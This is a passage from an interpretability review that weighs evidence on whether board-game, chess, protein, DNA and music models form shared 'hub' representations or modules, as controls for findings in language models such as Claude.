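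Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games. Neither received the rules or any description of the board. The random-game model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the tournament model's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the low error rates, because when the researchers removed all training games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

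They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong in the random-game model's best layer and 9.4% in the tournament model's. In an untrained network it got about 25% wrong, so even random layers preserve a good deal of information about the moves. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer of both trained models.

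*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the low accuracy of linear probes came from the labels. Labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. This format suits the game because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players. One circuit can detect a line of the opponent's discs whichever colour is moving, whereas a black-and-white format would need two.

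Both teams also edited the board state that probes can read from the model's activations, to check that the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for, for example, "the player's own disc on d3" to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal prediction and each missing legal move as an error. The edited model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 if its predictions had not changed. Li and colleagues used a more elaborate method and got similar results, even on boards that no legal game could produce.

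These edits show that the model uses its board, but they are weaker evidence that many computations share it. The researchers always took as many predictions as there were legal moves, so each illegal prediction also left out a legal move and counted as two errors. An average of 2.72 errors therefore means a typical edit should replace only one or two of the model's predictions.

Othello-GPT also seems able to predict legal moves without using its representation of the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes could read the whole board with the earliest layer at which the model's predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions sometimes became legal before the whole board was readable, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions as expected in late positions,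 so the model seems to combine a shortcut with a slower computation that uses the board. Claude's routine processing also largely bypasses its hub, although in Othello-GPT both routes serve the same task.

Work on single neurons is also consistent with several overlapping mechanisms. *From States to Dynamics* describes two such studies. One found a neuron that fires after a disc traps others, then flips the trapped discs in the board representation. The other found that neurons matching the trapping rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. If many such neurons read the same squares along the same directions, the board representation would be widely read. But matching a neuron's activity to a description of the board doesn't show which directions its input weights respond to. Measuring MLP gain would test this.

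### When the board is readable but unreliable

Two move sequences that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, should allow the same continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether Othello models follow this rule. The random-game model did well, but the tournament model failed. According to *From States to Dynamics*, the tournament model accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal moves. Yet Li and colleagues' probe had correctly decoded more than 90% of the board's squares from the tournament model. Being able to decode the board from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model treats the board as the state of the game.

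Two differences in training data could explain the gap between the tournament model and the random-game model. The tournament model was trained on human games, which follow familiar openings and strategies, and it had less than a hundredth as much data. Training a random-game model on 112,000 games would separate the two explanations.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises a more serious objection to calling the board a hub. It took models trained on Othello, fine-tuned them on small datasets with new, randomly generated outputs, and tested whether they extended those outputs consistently to other sequences with the same board. The models made legal moves nearly 100% of the time in ordinary play but did poorly on this test. A new computation should be able to use a hub's contents easily, and here it mostly didn't. However, fine-tuning changes the weights, and a small dataset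 can be fit in many ways, so the result limits claims about flexible reuse on new tasks more than claims about sharing within the original game.

### One model, two games

The best evidence of sharing comes from models that learned more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers with the same dimensions as Othello-GPT on pairs of games, with 20 million sequences from each. One variant flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Another removes trapped discs from the board and lets players move next to any of their own discs. The same moves can therefore produce different boards under different rules.

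The researchers trained separate linear probes for the two games in a mixed model and compared their directions. The cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers between ordinary Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs, and about 0.67 between ordinary Othello and the variant that removes discs. In both cases, vectors from one game's probe edited the model's representation of the other game's board almost as well as vectors from that game's own probe, so the model hadn't split into a separate network for each game.

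This is close to the swap tests on Claude, because two sets of rules respond to the same vector. The case is strongest for the two games with nearly identical directions. A vector with a cosine of 0.67 to the right one still has two-thirds of its length in the right direction. Chawla and colleagues also edited all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. Edits at several lower strengths would show whether the mismatch matters.

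A third variant kept the rules of Othello but scrambled which token stood for which square. The directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a cosine of about 0.03. The best rotation raised the cosine to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes aligned the same way. A single rotation of the activations also turned the model's predictions for one game into nearly perfect predictions for the other.

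Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learned the same abstract structure for both games. The layout is the same, but the model represents the two boards in different directions, so a circuit that reads one couldn't read the other without the rotation. By the definition of a hub, this is closer to two private formats than to one shared format. The researchers also cite Hua and colleagues (2024), who trained models on Othello in several vocabularies and found that the representations aligned only when the vocabularies shared some tokens. Tokens with a common meaning may lead training to settle on a common format. Text has many such tokens, since the same names and numbers appear across subjects.

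Where the games conflict, Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game the sequence comes from. Changing its activity changed which rules the model applied to an opening that both games allow. The model therefore seems to represent the board in mostly the same way for both games and use a small, separate mechanism to select the rules.

### Chess models trained on human games

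Chess has more kinds of pieces and more reasons to prefer one legal move over another. Adam Karvonen (2024) found that chess-playing language models represent both the board and the players' skill. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) report in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* that Karvonen's 16-layer model chose legal moves 99.8% of the time and that he raised its win rate by editing its activations along a direction for skill.

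Player skill is a promising candidate for a widely used representation. Weak players are more likely to overlook threats in any phase of the game, so an estimate of skill could improve almost every prediction. However, a higher win rate doesn't show that many circuits use the estimate, because one late mechanism that favours stronger moves could have the same effect. The estimate is useful because humans played the games, and it wouldn't help a model trained on random games.

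Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 94 million chess games from Lichess. A linear probe identified the piece and colour on each square with 95% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 78% from the input embeddings. The direction for a white bishop was approximately the sum of a direction for "white" and a direction for "bishop", so the model doesn't need an unrelated code for every combination. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) likewise treats squares and colours as separate concepts in Othello-GPT. Separating the parts makes a representation easier for different circuits to use, because a circuit can use the colour without the type of piece.

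The researchers also compared activations from different move sequences that reached the same position. The average cosine similarity exceeded that of random pairs by 0.24 after the first layer and 0.70 after the last. They conclude that the model's state depends on the position rather than the path to it. But unlike random pairs, sequences that reach the same position usually contain many of the same moves in a different order. A fairer comparison would use sequences that share just as many moves but lead to different positions.

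Edits with ordinary linear probes removed a piece from the model's internal representation of the board 88% of the time, judged by the probability the model gave to legal moves. Edits based on sparse autoencoders succeeded only 41% of the time. Researchers who use autoencoder features to look for a hub should therefore first check that editing those features can change the model's moves. The best layers for editing were earlier than the best layers for reading the board, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where the model uses the board.

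Skill can also affect where a computation takes place. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* found that the attention heads that matter for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie deeper at higher Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength), even though the network's weights stayed fixed. Researchers looking for a chess model's middle band might therefore average over several different bands unless they hold the rating constant.

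### Tracing a grandmaster-level network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero. The model learned from games against itself and plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. In a single pass, it solved 99.6% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move and 70.7% of those with a checkmate in five.

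The researchers approximated every MLP and attention layer with a sparse substitute that represents the layer's output using 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on each square. To see which features mattered for a move, they removed each feature's contribution and recorded the change in the move's probability. They then measured how removing one feature changed later features, and drew the results as a graph for each move.

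Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one recognisable pattern. On a five-point scale, MLP features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and MLP neurons 2.05. *Chessformer* (2026) also found features for tactics such as forks and pins in another chess transformer. These features were most active on the squares involved. A test for modules in Leela should therefore include features as well as single neurons.

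One position shows how Leela uses intermediate results. White's queen can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, because a bishop supports the queen there and Black's rook doesn't defend the square. A feature in the first layer marks the squares the rook covers. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Four later features for attack and defence on h7 fell to zero, and two others weakened.

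Several later features therefore depend on the rook's coverage, and some of them may read it directly. The bishop's support is a clearer example of shared directions. Three attention features in different layers carry this information to h7 in nearly the same format. The vectors they write have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random vectors. However, both examples come from one chosen position, and in some layers the sparse substitutes explained only a little over 60% of the variance.

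Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for Leela's two preferred moves across many positions. The average Jaccard overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 features in common, compared with 0.17% for random selection. When Leela strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1% and those for the other move by 1.8%. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves.

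The low overlap doesn't make the paths modules, because a module should matter for a kind of task across many positions, and two captures in the same position may require the same kind of computation on different squares. The architecture also favours separation, because Leela scores each move from the vectors on its starting and destination squares. When both moves began on the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%. An untrained copy would show how much separation this design produces by itself. The low overlap also isn't strong evidence against a hub, because a fact such as the rook's coverage could be available to many computations but affect only one of the two moves.

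Leela seems to represent future moves. According to Lin and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that support looking ahead. Lin and colleagues traced a similar computation in a position where White gives up a knight on g6 and then checkmates with a rook on h4. When Leela chose the knight move, features for the rook's attack were already active on h4, and a feature in the final layer carried that information to g6. Like "spider" in Claude's calculation of the number of legs, the future rook move is an intermediate result that the answer depends on. Looking ahead requires a chain of steps, but each step could pass its result to a single reader, so looking ahead alone isn't evidence of a hub. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network.

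### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

A model with reusable parts for the rules of chess should apply those rules in positions unlike any in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the engine Stockfish. They left out every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

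| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the rules much better than it followed good strategy. Some of the fall in agreement with Stockfish is harmless, because a starting position offers many good moves and Stockfish's first choice is only one of them. But in full games of Chess960, the model fell from third to fifth in a six-player tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it still made legal moves 96% of the time but came last.

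Mészáros and colleagues interpret the legal moves as evidence of compositional generalisation, which means applying known rules in new combinations. A network with shared parts could handle a third queen, but so could one with a separate circuit for queens on each square, provided training had included queens on all those squares. A better test would leave out of training every position with, for example, a rook on c6, then check whether the model can move a rook from there. Success would suggest that the model reuses a rule learned on other squares. Researchers would still have to examine the model's activity to find the shared part, and the study measured only behaviour.

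### Representation, reuse and capacity

The evidence is uneven across the three claims, and none of these studies measured the capacity of a hub.

| Model | Is the board represented? | Do many computations use the same representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes, according to probes and edits | Partly: edits produce the right legal moves, but the model has no other task |
| Othello-GPT, tournament games | Mostly readable, but the model treats identical boards differently | Not shown |
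| Othello models with two sets of rules | Yes | Yes for two sets of rules, if tokens keep their meaning |
| Chess GPT, human games | Yes, according to probes and edits | Edits change the moves, but nobody compared separate uses |
| Leela BT4 | The network receives the board and derives further facts | Several later features respond to one fact in a single position |
| 270-million-parameter chess model | The network receives the board | Not tested; legal moves in new positions are indirect evidence |

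A probe can read all 64 squares from Othello-GPT at once, while Claude's J-space usually has about 25 active vectors. This difference doesn't show that Othello-GPT lacks a capacity limit, because Claude's whole stream also holds far more than its J-space, and being able to probe a square doesn't show that later computations have equal access to it. To measure capacity, researchers would have to edit more and more squares at the same time and record when the later computations stop responding to all of them.

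### What a game leaves out

A chess model has to account for pins, threats and the value of pieces, but only to choose a move. It never has to use the same position to answer a question, write a summary and explain a mistake. Because its tasks vary so little, a missing hub or weak modules would be poor evidence that language is necessary for these structures.

Human game records also reintroduce some of what the control was meant to remove. They contain memorised openings, common mistakes and differences in skill, and learning these patterns improves prediction. Human games can also have an indirect influence. Mészáros and colleagues trained their model on moves from Stockfish, but the positions came from games on Lichess. Lin and colleagues used Lichess positions to find the features of Leela, although Leela itself learned from self-play.

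Leela was not trained on human moves, but its design differs from a language model's. It processes all 64 squares at once instead of a sequence of moves, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. It also has an extra module that adjusts attention to the geometry of the position, and it normalises the residual stream after each layer adds its output. If Leela had a hub that differed in form from Claude's, any of these design differences could be the reason.

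Othello-GPT learns from random games, which are free of human influence but can be predicted without strategy, while chess GPTs learn strategic play from human games. A next-move transformer trained on games between chess engines, with randomised openings, would learn from strategic play without using human games. It could have the same attention, normalisation and training objective as a small language model, leaving the training data as the main difference between them.

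## Protein and DNA models as controls

Chess games follow rules that people invented, even when both players are engines. Nobody designed the proteins found in nature, so if a model trained on them has a hub or modules, human language and human rules can't be the reason. Biologists and interpretability researchers have studied protein models closely, but mostly to learn about proteins or compare layers, and only some of their results are relevant to hubs and modules.

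### Proteins as training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a shape which largely determines what it does. Each of the twenty common amino acids has a one-letter code, so a protein database looks like text without spaces. Mutations change the letters more or less at random, and natural selection removes many of the changes that stop a protein from working.

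Protein folding leaves statistical traces in amino acid sequences. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negatively charged. A mutation that reverses one charge is more likely to survive if another mutation reverses the other. Biologists call this coevolution, and it lets a model predict one amino acid from another that may be hundreds of positions away.

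Text and protein sequences both have long-range dependencies, but an article's topic affects word choice throughout, while a contact in a protein links two particular positions. Both also contain a lot of repetition. A novel repeats its characters' names exactly, whereas repeated segments in a protein often become less alike as each copy mutates.

Proteins and English differ much more in their token frequencies. Leucine, the most common amino acid, makes up almost 10% of protein sequences, and tryptophan, one of the rarest, a little over 1%. In English, a few words are very common and most are extremely rare. Heap and colleagues suggested that rare words may explain why random language models look interpretable. No amino acid is that rare, so a feature that responds only to zinc-binding sites has to depend on context.

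Protein sequences also never include intermediate results, which writers often state in their text. If a protein model uses a fact such as whether a segment is buried inside the fold, it must represent that fact without outputting it.

### The categorical Jacobian

ESM-2 learns from sequences alone, yet its predictions contain a good deal of information about how proteins fold. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, extracted this information with a method they call the categorical Jacobian. They change one position of a protein to each of the twenty amino acids in turn, run the model each time, and record how every score at every position changes:

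J(i, a, j, b) = score of b at position j after changing position i to a − its original score

A protein of 100 amino acids requires 2,000 runs and produces four million numbers. For each pair of positions, the researchers combine the 400 numbers into one by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. They then correct for positions strongly linked to every other position. The pairs with the highest values are the predicted contacts.

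The method was tested on 1,431 proteins. In each protein, the test considered only pairs more than 24 positions apart and selected the strongest, taking half as many pairs as the protein had amino acids. On average, 80% of the selected pairs were real contacts. A standard linear model fitted separately to each protein's relatives reached 67%, and a classifier trained on known contacts and ESM-2's attention patterns reached 87%.

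Zhang and colleagues considered whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding, separate statistics for each protein family, or statistics for pairs of short motifs that many families share. They argue against the first possibility by citing earlier findings that ESM-2 does better on proteins with more relatives in its training data. They also tested 18 natural variants that lack part of a folded region. One variant of human myoglobin lacks two helices, which leaves a water-avoiding surface exposed. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's activations, still gave the remainder almost the same shape as in the complete protein. The real variant probably unfolds, although the researchers had no experimental structures to confirm this.

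To distinguish the other two explanations, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing the segments' neighbours restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing random positions. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, the model failed to predict the contact with 13 neighbours visible on each side but fully predicted it with 14. This favours shared motifs, since a model that had to identify the whole protein should benefit about as much from random positions. However, the researchers acknowledge that a continuous stretch might also make the whole protein easier to identify.

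Storing statistics for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take an estimated 261 billion parameters, while the largest ESM-2 model has 15 billion. Storing only about four contacts per position would take around 4 billion, and reusing motifs across families would reduce this further.

However, an accurate contact map isn't evidence of a hub. Applying the same calculation to a linear model returns the weights that link its positions, and a linear model has no intermediate layers in which a hub could form. If ESM-2 mostly looks up pairs of motifs, each result may have only one use, and under Nanda's argument there would be little pressure towards a common format.

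### Why the J-lens needs care in proteins

The categorical Jacobian measures the effect of actual substitutions in a single input sequence. The J-lens starts from a middle layer, uses derivatives, and averages over sequences and positions. Averaging suits Claude, where a direction for "France" promotes the same word in many contexts, but it could hide most of what a protein model computes about contacts.

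Suppose changing one amino acid in a protein of 300 raises glutamate's score by 2 at the one position it touches and has no effect at the other 298. The average effect is 2/299, or about 0.007. A direction that raised glutamate's score by 0.05 everywhere would look about seven times as important. Since the touching positions also differ between proteins, the averaged lens would mostly show general preferences for certain amino acids. Averaging separately over touching pairs would reduce this bias.

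The J-lens may have another problem because it relies on derivatives, which measure the output's response in the limit of very small input changes. Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the input by small amounts instead of replacing an amino acid outright, and the output hardly changed. Predicted contacts became more accurate as the changes grew, and complete replacement worked best.

Input vectors may be a special case, because ESM-2's training included no mixtures such as 99% lysine and 1% glutamate. Claude's middle layers also responded abruptly when researchers mixed two countries in the input. The J-lens may avoid this problem because it starts after some of this processing. Before using it on ESM-2, researchers should check whether derivatives at the chosen layer predict the effect of a full swap at that layer.

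### Layer geometry in proteins, images and text

Before anyone compared hubs, researchers looked for similarities in the overall shape of activations. One measure of this shape is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated this from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. If μ is the second distance divided by the first and d is the dimension, then under the method's assumptions

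P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 15% farther away than its nearest in 5 dimensions, but only about 2% farther in 30, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

In three sizes of ESM-2, the estimate rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, and rose again near the output. In Image GPT, a transformer that predicts the next pixel, it also rose early and then fell, though only to about 22 in the two larger models, before rising to a second, shallower peak. The profile was flat in both kinds of model before training, so the early peak develops during training, and it can do so without text, under masked or next-token training.

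The layers after the peak also contained the most abstract information. In ESM-2, Valeriani and colleagues examined each protein's ten nearest neighbours, excluding close relatives. About 80% of these neighbours were distant relatives with similar structures in the low-dimensional layers, but only 40% were in the last hidden layer. In Image GPT, pictures of the same kind of object were also most often neighbours near the dip after the first peak.

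The first results from text were less clear. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had three peaks, although its activations were best sorted by sentiment at the first dip. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) then identified a distinct high-dimensional phase in five language models. It reports that representations first become useful for other tasks during this phase, whereas Valeriani and colleagues found the most abstract information after the peak. Both could be true if the information appears at the peak and becomes easier to separate afterwards, but the domains agree less closely than their similar curves suggest.

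In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) confirm that estimates rise in the early layers of many networks but argue that these estimates don't measure intrinsic dimension. Nearly every common type of layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it can't increase the true dimension of a set, just as stretching a sheet of paper can't turn it into a solid block. For a model that takes tokens, whether amino acids or words, the true dimension is zero at every layer because sequences of a given length can produce only a finite number of points.

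In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rose and fell closely with a different quantity, which measures how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over directions. They found the same link in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Later work therefore supports the common pattern but not its original interpretation. Networks without attention also show the pattern, so it doesn't require the transformer architecture. The profile might help researchers choose layers to examine, but it gives little information about how many later computations use what those layers contain.

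### What different layers do

Skipping layers provides more direct evidence. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested 26 protein models from seven model families. They skipped one layer at a time at some sequence positions and measured the effect on later layers at the other positions. In most models, skipping an early or middle layer changed later computations substantially, while skipping a late one changed them little. The late layers mainly refined a prediction that earlier layers had formed. In ESM-2, this difference grew with model size.

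Other researchers had already reported this pattern in language models, and in Claude the J-lens readouts also become next-token predictions near the end. The protein models included ones trained with masked, next-token or diffusion objectives, so this division of labour doesn't seem to depend on any one of them. But like look-ahead in Leela, this isn't in itself evidence of a hub.

ESM3, a protein model that can take either a sequence or a three-dimensional structure as input, didn't fit the pattern. Siji and colleagues gave it the sequence alone and then the structure alone, and found that the activations were highly similar across the first 60% of layers, then diverged. Skipping layers in the first half had relatively little effect.

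A common format for two kinds of input is one expected feature of a hub. But high cosine similarity can also come from a large component that is the same for every protein. Comparing the sequence of one protein with the structure of another would measure this component. The researchers would then have to swap the shared representations and check whether predictions changed correctly for both kinds of input.

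### Features in protein models

*InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the smallest ESM-2, expanding 320 coordinates to 10,420 features. These autoencoders are a possible source of hub directions. The features matched far more known biological concepts than the original coordinates did. Changing a feature at some amino acids also altered the model's predictions at others, so at least some features affect the model's computation.

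*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a much larger autoencoder trained on one layer of ESM-C, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each amino acid. GPT-5 agents wrote a description of each feature and assigned 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites for other molecules, 2,254 to protein domains and 1,189 to catalysis.

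These categories describe what activates a feature, not how it affects predictions, so they are not modules. A feature for a binding site might affect many kinds of prediction or none. The descriptions also need an untrained baseline, although the gap between trained and untrained models may be wider for proteins than for text, as it was for chess, because protein sequences contain so few rare tokens.

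### Circuits for repeated segments

The closest evidence on shared components comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ESM3 and ESM-C on protein segments that occur twice, with one amino acid hidden in one copy so that the models could recover it from the other. The tests used exact repeats in random sequences, exact repeats in natural proteins, and approximate repeats in natural proteins, where the copies differ at up to half their positions. Both models were at least 99% accurate on exact repeats and about 79% accurate on approximate ones.

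To find the components responsible, they replaced each amino acid in the visible copy with a chemically similar one and applied a version of attribution patching. They then left the most important attention heads and MLP layers unchanged and replaced the activity of the rest with their activity on the altered sequence. In ESM3, about 14% of components were enough to preserve 85% of the model's performance on exact repeats, and about 17% were enough to do so on approximate repeats.

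The three circuits overlapped heavily. The circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the other two and could do their tasks, but the other two couldn't fully handle approximate repeats. ESM3 therefore seems to use a common mechanism for all repeats and add further parts when the copies differ.

Part of this mechanism also appears in language models. An induction head finds an earlier place where the context matches the current one and copies what appeared there. Of the 149 attention heads that reliably mattered for approximate repeats in ESM3, seven were induction heads, 99 attended to positions a fixed distance away, and 43 favoured particular amino acids. Many of the important MLP neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which helps the model match imperfect copies. Other neurons responded to repeated segments and often lowered the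 correct answer's score.

Induction heads can therefore develop without language and without next-token training. But proteins and text both contain many repeats, so this doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of repetition in the data.

It doesn't test for modules either, because that requires comparing different kinds of task, and these three are all the same kind. Comparing whole MLP layers is also too coarse. The circuit for approximate repeats included most of ESM3's MLP layers, so any other circuit that used most of them would overlap with it, even if the two used different neurons within each layer.

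Pomerants and colleagues identified individual neurons, and about 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer were enough to recover almost all of the circuit's performance. They report that Nainani and colleagues (2025) traced circuits for contacts in two proteins, and *Retrieval and competition* (2026) examines how a protein model starts a protein. Researchers could now run a proper module test by selecting neurons for all three kinds of task in one model and comparing the overlap within and between kinds.

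The work on repeats also shows that single neurons in protein models can be easy to interpret. This doesn't contradict *InterPLM*, because its 320 "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, while Pomerants and colleagues studied neurons inside the MLP layers, where the activation function applies to each unit separately.

### The brain-score control

Protein models have already served as controls for a different claim, that language models' activity resembles activity in the human brain. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used brain scans of six people reading 243 sentences. For each model, Parra fitted a regression on 80% of the sentences to predict activity in the brain's language areas from the model's activations, then tested it on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, divided by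 0.32, an estimate of the highest correlation that the noisy scans allow.

The weakest text-trained model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.23, while three protein models (two ESM-2 models and ProtBert) scored at most 0.03. All four learned by masked-token prediction, and Parra concludes that training on language is critical for the resemblance.

Testing how well a model's activations predict people's responses to sentences measures the content of those activations, not their organisation. ESM-2 could have a hub for facts about proteins and clearly separate modules and still score zero, because those facts don't help predict how a person responds to a sentence about a dog. A high score wouldn't show that a model has a hub or modules either.

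Even as evidence about brain responses, the comparison may overstate the effect of training. Parra doesn't explain how the protein models processed English sentences. Their vocabularies have letters for amino acids but no words, so "the" might have been read as threonine, histidine and glutamate. Having words as tokens may help even untrained models, like those Pasquiou and colleagues tested. Testing an untrained copy of XLM-RoBERTa would show how much of the gap comes from this advantage. Models trained on computer code would also be a fairer comparison, because many of them accept English words as input.

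### DNA models

DNA has only four letters, so at most three independent J-lens directions would affect a model's choice between them. But some DNA models learn by next-token prediction, as most language models do. The best known is the Arc Institute's Evo 2. Sergey Ovchinnikov, who helped develop the categorical Jacobian, says that applying it to Evo 2 detects interactions within RNA molecules.

Evo 2 also seems capable of in-context learning, picking up a pattern from examples in the input without any change to its weights. Breslow and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 and language models on matching symbolic puzzles, written in nucleotides for Evo 2 and in ordinary symbols for the language models. Both kinds of model improved steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples. This is evidence against the view of some researchers that in-context learning comes from special properties of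 human language.

Evo 2 is weaker evidence about transformers because most of its layers replace attention with convolutions, which combine nearby or distant positions using learned filters. If Evo 2 had no hub, the reason could be its data or its architecture. A standard transformer trained on DNA would be a better control.

### Choosing a protein model

Protein models have a clear advantage over most board-game models in size. The largest ESM-2 model has 15 billion parameters, not far below the smallest model in which Han and colleagues found modules, so a negative result would be harder to attribute to size. The remaining differences depend on the model.

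| Model | Training data | Objective | Main complication as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Protein sequences | Masked tokens | Uses context on both sides |
| ProGen2 | Protein sequences | Next token | Small vocabulary, as in all these models |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Masked tokens | Several kinds of input and output |
| Evo 2 | DNA | Next token | Mostly convolutional layers |

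ProGen2 is the closest match to an ordinary language model. ESM-2 is better understood, but its fairest comparison is a masked language model such as BERT. Running the same tests on both pairs would also show whether the training objective matters. For all four models, researchers would have to look for hub directions beyond the small vocabulary.

Related sequences are a problem when protein and DNA models are used as controls. Proteins from one family resemble one another because they share an ancestor, so a model can do well on a test by recognising the family. If the test for binding sites uses mostly one family and the test for contacts uses another, neurons that recognise the families could look like separate modules for binding sites and contacts. The tests should therefore all include many families in similar proportions. Researchers should also repeat the tests on families left out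 of training, which usually means training a new model.

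## Music and machine code as controls

Proteins are a clean control because they have no human author, but this also makes a negative result harder to interpret. If a protein model had no hub, the reason could be the absence of language or the absence of human authorship. Music and computer code are closer to text than proteins are, because people write both and both have nested and repeated structure. A musical phrase belongs to a longer section, and a theme returns later in altered form. In code, one loop can contain another, and a variable set on one line may appear again fifty lines later. If models of music and code had a hub and protein models didn't, this kind of structure might be enough to produce one without language.

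Music also has patterns that text lacks. *Multitrack Music Transformer* (2022) reports that several attention heads in a music model favoured notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats back. Such heads would be of little use in a language model, so some differences between music models and language models will come from musical rhythm.

### Music models that take in text

Many music generators are poor controls because language is part of their input. Meta's MusicGen, for example, generates audio from a written description. A separate language model, the text encoder, turns the description into vectors that the music transformer attends to.

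Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of a large and a small version of MusicGen. They kept only features that were active in 1–25% of tracks, which left 4,697. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums or baroque harpsichord. Others had no standard name, such as one for a single instrument playing a single note. The total is weak evidence about the model, because half of the features came from one autoencoder on an early layer and different autoencoders sometimes found the same concept. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of MusicGen would show how many features depend on training.

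The researchers then added individual features' vectors to the residual stream. Depending on the autoencoder, 15–35% of features moved the music closer to the clips that activated them most. Ten listeners also compared clips for the 50 features that worked best. In 100 trials, they matched the steered clip to the target 66 times, and the unsteered clip and one steered in a random direction 17 times each. Some features therefore affect the output, but making music sound more like a harpsichord doesn't show that many computations use the harpsichord feature. Hubs and modules consist of relations between features, and *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) notes that such studies examine features individually and overlook these relations.

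Singh and colleagues recorded MusicGen's activations without a text prompt, to study how it organises music rather than how it responds to words. But MusicGen learned from music paired with text descriptions, so its features may separate genres partly because people write about genres. Omitting the prompt during recording wouldn't remove that effect of training.

Some of MusicGen's attention heads may also specialise. *SMITIN* (2024) compared recordings with copies that lacked one instrument, and found that some heads were much better than others for detecting a given instrument. This shows what a head's output contains, but doesn't establish which predictions depend on that output.

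YuE2 takes in even more language, because users give it lyrics and a description of the style. It writes a score, then turns it into audio. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) compared its activations with and without a style description to find the neurons and attention heads that carry each of five styles. They then removed the description and added the description's average effect to these components. By an automatic measure, 133 of 150 songs had the intended style, compared with 113 when YuE2 received the description and 34 when they used random components.

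Even for the same style, the neurons selected as important at the start of the score barely overlapped with those selected later. YuE2 sets the key and tempo at the start and generates notes afterwards, so one style may require several computations. A module test on music should compare tasks at similar points in a piece, or a single task could look like several modules. The style circuit may also include whatever YuE2 uses to process English, because the researchers found the circuit by adding and removing English words.

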